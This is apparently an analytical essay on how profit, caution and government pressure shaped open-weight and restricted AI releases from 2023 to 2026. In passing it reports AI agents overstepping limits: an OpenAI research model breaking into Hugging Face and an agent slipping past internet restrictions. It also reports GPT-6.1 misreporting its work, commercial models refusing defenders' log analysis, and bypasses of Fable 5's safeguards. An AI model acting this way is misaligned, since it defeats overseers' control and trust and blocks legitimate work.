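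A month later Meta changed direction again. It published Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In an essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's 6,542-word essay and no mention of advertising.

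Meta's view of whether openness was safe therefore changed along with its release plans. In 2023 it said openness made models safer, in 2025 that openness required care, and in 2026 that the greater danger was a few companies controlling AI. Meta may have changed its mind honestly, but models were much more capable by 2026, which should have made it more worried about publishing them.

The October release is still the best evidence that Meta does not limit its open releases to models it cannot sell. In July, Meta refused to let outside platforms such as OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, offer Muse Spark 1.1. By October, as Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes, it was letting OpenRouter and several others run version 1.2, so it was no longer the only seller.

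The sacrifice was probably small, since Meta had kept its prices low and its licence lets "many developers", though not all, use the model for free. Meta also hopes to earn money elsewhere. Its personal agent, Muse, is free up to a limit, and heavy users can pay for a subscription. Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast that Meta might eventually take a small cut of the transactions Muse carries out, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He also said in the interview that not everything Meta does is open source.

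### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's response

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, published R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem step by step before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the work with almost no conditions. It also published six smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

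DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its hosted version of R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Because other companies could host R1 too, DeepSeek could not have raised its price far above the cost of running the model. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, and the reinforcement-learning stage that produced R1 cost about $294,000 more. Outside estimates for Llama 3.1's largest version were around $170 million. Taboga warns that DeepSeek's figures were mostly self-reported and that later analysts doubted them.

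R1 soon influenced OpenAI. Eleven days after its release, Altman wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that not all his colleagues agreed and open source was not the company's top priority. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller of the two could run on a good home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger on a single specialised chip.

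Altman postponed gpt-oss twice that summer. He attributed the June delay to an unexpected research result. In July he wrote on X that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were out. Before releasing the model, OpenAI also retrained a copy as an attacker might and tested it. This was sensible, since testing only the version that refuses harmful requests shows little about what people can do with a copy they control. But the safety delay lasted only about three weeks and cost OpenAI no sales, because it did not plan to charge for the model. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-5, a model it did sell, which came out the same month as gpt-oss.

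Google also publishes its small Gemma models and sells access to its strongest models. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, gives its Nemotron models away to people who will need chips to run them.

### Kimi K3: eleven days of paid access

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and began selling access the same day. It published the weights on 27 July. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI had published the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced each model.

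Moonshot was the only seller for those eleven days, but it probably earned little from this. In June its revenue was running at about $300 million a year, or roughly $9 million in eleven days. It also had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. It probably gained more from investors' attention, since it was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. The gap may also have had a technical purpose, such as giving other companies time to prepare to run a very large model.

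Moonshot also lost fewer customers by publishing K3's weights than one might expect. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Most businesses will therefore keep paying someone to host it, although the host may be one of Moonshot's competitors.

K3 was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens, against $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used many more tokens than most models to reach an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 to run its full set of tests on K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it spent on Sol. Testing GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, cost $712.

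### How share prices moved

Taboga compared share prices in the days around the two Chinese releases. The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
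| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga thinks investors took R1 as a sign that companies could train leading models cheaply and might need fewer chips, which was bad for Nvidia. K3 offered no such savings, but it added another strong supplier at the existing price. The companies hit hardest were Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that sold similar models and had few other sources of income. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish good open models but have large businesses in shopping, games and cloud computing, barely moved. This fits the theory that a free model hurts companies that depend on selling models much more than those with other sources of income.

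We can't tell from these figures what the releases caused, because both came out during an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, which are a poor substitute for real shares. Meta had started selling model access a week before K3 came out, but this is not a convincing explanation for its different results, because Alphabet fell further and had been selling models for years.

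The longer record is better evidence of how free models affect paid ones. Weekly use of AI models on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but their weekly use still grew almost fortyfold. Some customers with unusually large bills did switch. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all of its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Overall, free models seem to have slowed the growth of paid ones without reducing their use.

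Rivals also responded to K3 with new releases. K3 had ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, and a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Taboga found no public evidence of this, though the gap was so short that Anthropic must have largely finished the model before K3 appeared.

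### Whom withholding delays

In a paper first published in July 2026, Commey asks when keeping weights private makes the world safer. The central idea is that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something equally useful elsewhere. Commey models a laboratory that already holds a dangerous but useful AI model, and three groups who might use it.

- Sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, can steal weights, copy a hosted model or use a foreign one.
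- Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders are the many people and organisations that protect software and other systems, often with small budgets.

Each group finds a substitute at a random time, and a rate *λ* measures how quickly. The average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is *e* to the power of −*λt*. A release would raise the group's expected access at that date by the same amount. The table below uses Commey's illustrative rates for sophisticated attackers and defenders, and assumes that opportunists never find a substitute.

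| Group | Rate *λ* | Chance of a substitute within a year if the developer withholds | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | 0% | 100 points |

On these numbers, withholding the model delays defenders more than it delays governments, but it delays opportunists most of all, so the first two rows alone do not justify publishing. Whether to publish depends on how much harm opportunists would do and how well defenders would use the model.

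Commercial models' refusals can hinder defenders, as an incident at Hugging Face showed in July 2026. An AI agent broke into the company's systems, and when staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on the company's own machines. The intruder was an unreleased OpenAI research model running in a test with reduced safeguards, so keeping the model for internal use had not contained it.

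If a rival publishes an equally good model, everyone's rate rises, so a developer that withholds its own model delays nobody for long and may deprive defenders of a better tool. This is the strongest argument for opening a model when others are doing so anyway, and Commey's mathematics support it as long as the rival's model is a substitute. K3 was a substitute for a government with 64 specialised chips, but much less so for a lone criminal. The argument also has the same weakness as the competitor clauses in the safety policies, because every developer that publishes gives the others a reason to do the same.

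Commey compared four policies: keeping control of the model, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3%, and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, keeping control was best in 32.3% of combinations, about as often as publishing with safeguards. Nobody has measured the rates that Commey's analysis assumes, so it is more useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

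It does show that a short head start helps defenders little. At Commey's illustrative rates, a typical selected defender with a one-year head start has about a 70% chance of putting the model to use before publication and before attackers find a substitute. With eleven days, the gap between K3's launch and the release of its weights, the chance would be about 7%. Even that overstates the benefit of K3's delay, since Moonshot sold access to the general public during those days.

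Commey also explains why a developer's interests are a poor guide to whether it should release a model. A company that sells access keeps its revenue and its customers' dependence by withholding the weights, whether or not this protects anyone, so it may withhold too much. A company that publishes weights to weaken competitors or set a technical standard gains even if misuse harms other people, so it may publish too much.

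### Principle and price

Developers also have reasons for openness unrelated to sales, such as outside scrutiny and data privacy. Governments care about national standing too. China's 2025 plan for AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities, and the American plan from the same month supports open weights. Some critics suspect that American companies warn about Chinese open models partly to protect their own sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

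DeepSeek is the best evidence for these motives. It released R1, a model close to the frontier, under one of the most permissive licences available, and later published a peer-reviewed account of the work. By letting others host R1, it gave up the ability to charge much more than the model cost to run. The release also quickly made DeepSeek famous, which a company backed by a hedge fund may value more than fees.

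A company's motives for publishing a model are easier to tell apart when its prospects of selling the model improve. OpenAI published GPT-2 when it had nothing to sell and withheld GPT-3's weights once it had a paid service. Meta closed its models when it planned to charge for them. Moonshot sold access first and published afterwards. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's return to publishing are only partial exceptions, because DeepSeek had other backing and Meta had other income. Zhipu and MiniMax are clearer exceptions, because both regularly publish strong models although they have little else to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their best models closed for as long as they have sold them. Principle may explain why a company wants to publish, but the sales it would lose seem to strongly influence whether it does.

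A company that stops releasing open models can't recall the ones it has already released. Meta stopped publishing its best work in April 2026, but people kept the copies of Llama they had downloaded. Meta gave the open version of Muse Spark extra safety training, but Tom's Hardware reports that versions of other open models with their refusals removed are already available on Hugging Face and elsewhere. Commey therefore counts a one-off cost against every open release for harm that nobody can later prevent by withdrawing the model. The commercial benefit of a free model fades once a better one appears, usually within months, but people can misuse the old one for as long as copies exist.

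## Claude Mythos Preview: held back in April 2026, sold with safeguards in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and refused to sell it to the public. Anthropic kept nearly all control over the model, unlike Meta and DeepSeek, which had given up control of theirs. Nine weeks later it put a version with safeguards on general sale, and three days after that an order from the US government led it to take that version down.

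| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives about 50 organisations access |
| Late April | The White House opposes adding about 70 more |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches off both models |
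| 26 June | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### From fifty organisations to the public

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

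Anthropic chose a limited release, which it called Project Glasswing, so that the makers of important software could repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities and said its safety policy had not required the restriction.

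On the day of the announcement, a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model without permission, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. This made officials more nervous when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations later that month. They also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the model for government users, which already included the National Security Agency. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, for a total of about 200.

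On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its existing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When someone asks Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seems to be copying its abilities to train a rival model, the classifiers send the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview but twice the price of Opus.

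### Caution, capacity or publicity

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview purely for safety. Some sceptics thought the real reason was that the company could not meet demand, as Lee (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*. Others suspected a publicity stunt, as some had with GPT-2 in 2019. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Caution | Shortage of computing capacity | Publicity |
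|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Low or free for defenders | High, with few free credits | Unimportant, since attention is the reward |
| Date of the wider release | When safeguards work | When new chips arrive | Close to a funding round or share sale |
| Partners | Makers of software that many people rely on | Few, and able to pay | Famous names, widely announced |
| Public version | Dangerous abilities blocked, at some cost to customers | Limits on how much anyone can use | Soon after the headlines, with little changed |

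The April price fits a chip shortage best, because it was high enough to discourage casual use. In June Anthropic charged less for a model it called comparable or somewhat stronger, so either the model had become much cheaper to run or the April price had been well above its cost. The free credits are evidence against a shortage, since a company desperate for chips does not usually give their use away. But the credits were worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter.

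The date of the wider release is awkward for Anthropic's explanation. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it had "yet to develop". A week later it launched Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. It must have known on 2 June how far along they were, because it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch. On a generous reading, it may have meant safeguards precise enough to let legitimate security work through, which Fable 5's were not.

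Anthropic launched even though testing had not ruled out a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. An outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing one, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic disclosed this, as OpenAI had disclosed the unfinished test of GPT-4. Anthropic argued that no developer could rule out such jailbreaks, and that it needed only to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

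Anthropic was also seeking investors. In April it was worth around $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought holding back Mythos could benefit the company in the long run. In May, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. The increase is consistent with holding back Mythos for publicity, but Anthropic's revenue also more than doubled that quarter, which gave investors a simpler reason to pay more.

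Caution and publicity explain Anthropic's choice of partners in April about equally well, because the companies whose software most people rely on are also famous. The June expansion fits caution better. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and chose many from unglamorous fields such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also quadrupled the number of users, which a company with no spare capacity would have avoided.

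The best evidence comes from the two versions that Anthropic released together in June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same price and underlying model, so they presumably need about the same computing power for each request. Yet Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and restricted Mythos 5. A shortage of chips cannot explain that difference, but the danger of the unguarded version can. The restriction was still in place in November, when, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security teams and life scientists could use the newest Mythos, by then cheaper still at $8 and $40.

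Capacity did affect the June launch in another way. Subscribers were to get Fable 5 at no extra cost for two weeks, then pay separately for it until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to their plans. The earlier answer that "compute is not a constraint" was about serving 120 organisations, so it does not show that Anthropic could have served everyone in April. If it could not, it gave up less by holding the model back than it seemed to, much as with the first Claude in 2022.

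If the danger was not real, publicity would be the more likely motive for holding the model back. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, in a simplified setting. He felt that "we were played". But Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find and repair 271 flaws, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary.

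Caution best explains why Anthropic restricted the model without safeguards and still does. Publicity explains the style of the announcement, with its list of famous partners, better than it explains the restriction. Shortage probably influenced the price and the terms for subscribers.

### A head start for defenders

A limited release to defenders is useful only if they can repair software before attackers get equally good tools. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) treats the release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker.

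The developer moves first, choosing how many weeks to give the new model to the defender alone before making it public, or choosing never to release it. The defender and the attacker then race over the same flaws in a piece of software. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a repair to protect users, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit (a working attack). After the repair ships, the attacker can also work backwards from it to find the flaw. Users install repairs at about 11% of machines a week, so protection is complete only after nine weeks.

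Each week, each side attempts one step, and a better model makes success more likely. An attacker who has found a flaw has a 14% chance of building an exploit each week with Opus 4.6 and a 26% chance with Mythos Preview. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The times below are the sums of these averages, plus one week for shipping, and leave out the shortcut of working backwards from a repair.

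| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's average time to an exploit | Defender's average time to ship a repair | Who finishes first, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both but helps the attacker more, because Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits and the attacker has fewer steps to complete. The defender therefore gains from having a better model than the attacker, not from how good the newest model is. Across five models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, giving both sides each new model left the defender's losses almost unchanged, while attacks became more frequent.

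For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues solved the single-flaw game 150 times, using different plausible success rates. A head start for the defender was the best policy in 95% of the runs. Its median length was 12 weeks, with the middle 80% of runs between 9 and 15. Compared with immediate public release, it reduced attacks by 23% on average and saved the defender 2.17 units of damage, where one unit is a week of attacks on an unrepaired flaw. The middle 80% of those savings ran from 0.66 to 3.66, so the benefit was almost always positive but its size was very uncertain. With two flaws and the central estimates, the best head start was 24 weeks, and it reduced attacks by about a fifth.

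Anthropic's partners had nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. That is at the short end of the study's range for one flaw and far below its 24 weeks for two. The comparison is loose because the study does not include safeguards, while Fable 5 gave attackers the better model only to the extent that they could get round its safeguards.

There are larger reasons not to treat the number of weeks as a recommendation. The success rates are estimates that the language model GPT-5.1 made from test results while playing five imaginary security experts. The ranges reflect only how much those five disagreed, and they probably share many mistakes because the same model played them all. The 24-week answer also depends on the assumption that each week of delay costs the developer 0.05 units, and a higher cost shortens the best head start. The researchers say their study identifies a strategy, not a precise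 duration.

The study also assumes that the developer cares about the defender's losses as much as the defender does. A developer that counted only the cost of delay would release the model to everyone at once. The study can therefore show that Anthropic's policy made sense for a company that cared about defenders, but not that Anthropic cared about them.

Finally, the study assumes only one developer, so the attacker stays a generation behind for as long as that developer waits. In practice, a rival can end the head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months after the April announcement, the US government judged that OpenAI already had such a model.

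### The government steps in

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release. Ten days later, before the scheme existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

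The cause was a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. PBS reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised it with White House officials. Amazon had little obvious commercial reason to report it, since it owns part of Anthropic and sells access to Claude. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws.

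Even if Anthropic was right about the method, it could look inconsistent, because in April it had stressed how dangerous its new model was and in June it stressed how little harm a bypass had done. The claims are compatible, since the April one was about the model without safeguards. But the analyst Ben Thompson asked in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable at all, and then fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Anthropic answered that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open legal process.

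On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had good reason to settle, since it had just begun the process of selling shares and investors would not like a company whose models the government could switch off at will.

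In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with officials, and a wider release followed in July.

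OpenAI would have preferred to sell the model more widely. It had concluded that the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, and had paired the model with what it called its most robust safeguards. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". It agreed to a short limited preview because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. The request was formally voluntary, but the government had just forced the best model of OpenAI's main rival off the market.

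Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The government published no criteria and allowed no appeal, so officials could favour one company over another.

Government pressure, rather than profit or the companies' own caution, set these dates. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best model, which it believed was safe to sell, and OpenAI delayed a model that its policy did not require it to hold back. Such pressure can also make the influence of profit and caution harder to see. Someone who saw only OpenAI's limited preview might have credited the company with restraint, though it had said it did not want the limits to be permanent.

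### What a limited release can earn

A company can still earn revenue from a limited release. In April, Anthropic offered credits worth about $2 million to each of some 50 organisations. If 200 organisations each spent that much every quarter, Anthropic would earn $400 million a quarter, or about 3.5% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic has not published its income from Mythos, but it suggests that the fees alone were worth little compared with a general release.

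The indirect returns may be larger. Partners that build Mythos into their security work are likely to keep buying from Anthropic, and many of them are among the largest companies in the world. Some partners also helped to sell the model. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offered Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. Anthropic launched Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan software and suggest repairs, at a time when Mythos had made people worry about flaws in their software. The April price gave Anthropic a favorable comparison for Fable 5, which it could describe as costing less than half as much as Mythos Preview, although Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models then on sale.

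Some of the safeguards protect Anthropic's position as well as the public. The classifiers block attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers, which Anthropic says prevents dangerous abilities from spreading without safeguards. The block also prevents rivals from copying Anthropic's product. At launch, Anthropic also secretly made Fable 5 less useful to people building advanced language models, to avoid speeding up other developers. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it agreed to send those requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

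Anthropic also began to keep business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and said the change hurt it with customers. Thompson suspects that Anthropic will eventually train on the data because it is so valuable. Still, he thinks the company's leaders sincerely believe their safety reasons, and that this sincerity is why those reasons help so much with recruiting and business.

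Anthropic loses the most revenue from restraint when its safeguards turn away people who would pay. It made Fable 5 hand most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, which frustrated scientists with harmless questions. Anthropic accepted this to release the model sooner, and planned to narrow the blocks later. Security teams and biologists are the likely buyers of Mythos without safeguards, and since October Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. As the vetting improves, the customers Anthropic still refuses will increasingly be those who cannot show a legitimate use, and losing them costs the company very little.

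## The delays of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided when Anthropic and OpenAI could sell their best models. In the autumn the two companies held models back without a government order. OpenAI cancelled a release it had planned for October, and Anthropic put off training its next model and stopped releasing new frontier models to the public. These decisions are the hardest test of the view that money drives releases, because each seems to have reduced the company's sales. But both companies also launched several models in the same weeks, and Anthropic carried out the largest initial share sale on record.

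| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower AI development |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and halts training of its most powerful models |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-October | Google begins releasing its Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus mentions a delay in training a new model |
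| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week training delay, a 14-day rule and a pause in general releases |

### A call to slow down, and the launches that followed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was a serious incident at OpenAI in July involving models that were being tested. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misbehaving AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

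Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the proposal. President Trump rejected it.

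Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Amodei had allowed for such releases by writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only taking enough time to make models safe. Opus 5.5 was also cheaper than Fable 5.1, so releasing it did not necessarily advance the frontier. That defence does not apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model available.

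OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before giving it to a limited set of users in September. Later that month, it halted training of its most powerful models after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. OpenAI said its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was separate.

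GPT-6.1 wrote better than GPT-6 and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, went ahead without asking them, and used outside tools when that could be risky. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. In *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to overstep.

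After the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to let deception and unreliability block a launch even when other results looked good. It held back GPT-6.1 on those grounds, although the model's other results looked good.

Google put limits on its Gemini 4 Argon model but did not slow its launches much. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

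### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's loss was probably modest. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old when the company cancelled its successor. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that Sol and Luna had come out the week before the cancellation and that more models were on the way. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so OpenAI went without an improved flagship for between two and seven weeks. It also hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model. If it did, much of the money spent on training was not wasted.

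A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. Businesses pay for agents to do work unsupervised, and an agent that misreports its work is a bad product. The political timing also mattered, because a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents and OpenAI's executives were due to meet the president and the Speaker of the House the next day. But OpenAI's annual developers' conference was also the next day, an awkward time to admit that a flagship model had failed. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch, but weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of money.

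The cost of Anthropic's training delay is easier to estimate. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders, and said it had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

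If the next model came out six weeks late as a result and every customer stayed, Anthropic would lose about $0.6 billion, on the assumptions used earlier for a one-week delay. If a fifth of the spending on its recent models also moved to a rival for half a year, the loss would be about $6.5 billion. These losses equal under 1% and about 8% of the $81 billion raised in the share sale. Both estimates use revenue from the third quarter of 2026. The actual loss could be larger because it would come in 2027, when revenue may be much higher, but Anthropic might also reduce it by making up some of the lost time.

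Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic was pausing general releases until it is better at detecting misuse. The pause had probably cost little by early December. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out seven weeks apart, and at that rate the next major release would not have been due until the end of the month. The pause could become more expensive, because it has no end date.

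Amodei described a larger sacrifice in October, when he wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Outsiders cannot check that estimate.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the November delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an AP report carried by WPXI. The company had been worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so the rise added about $260 billion to its value. Most of that rise may have been unrelated to the delay. According to Tech Trenches, the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

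### How much time the delay buys

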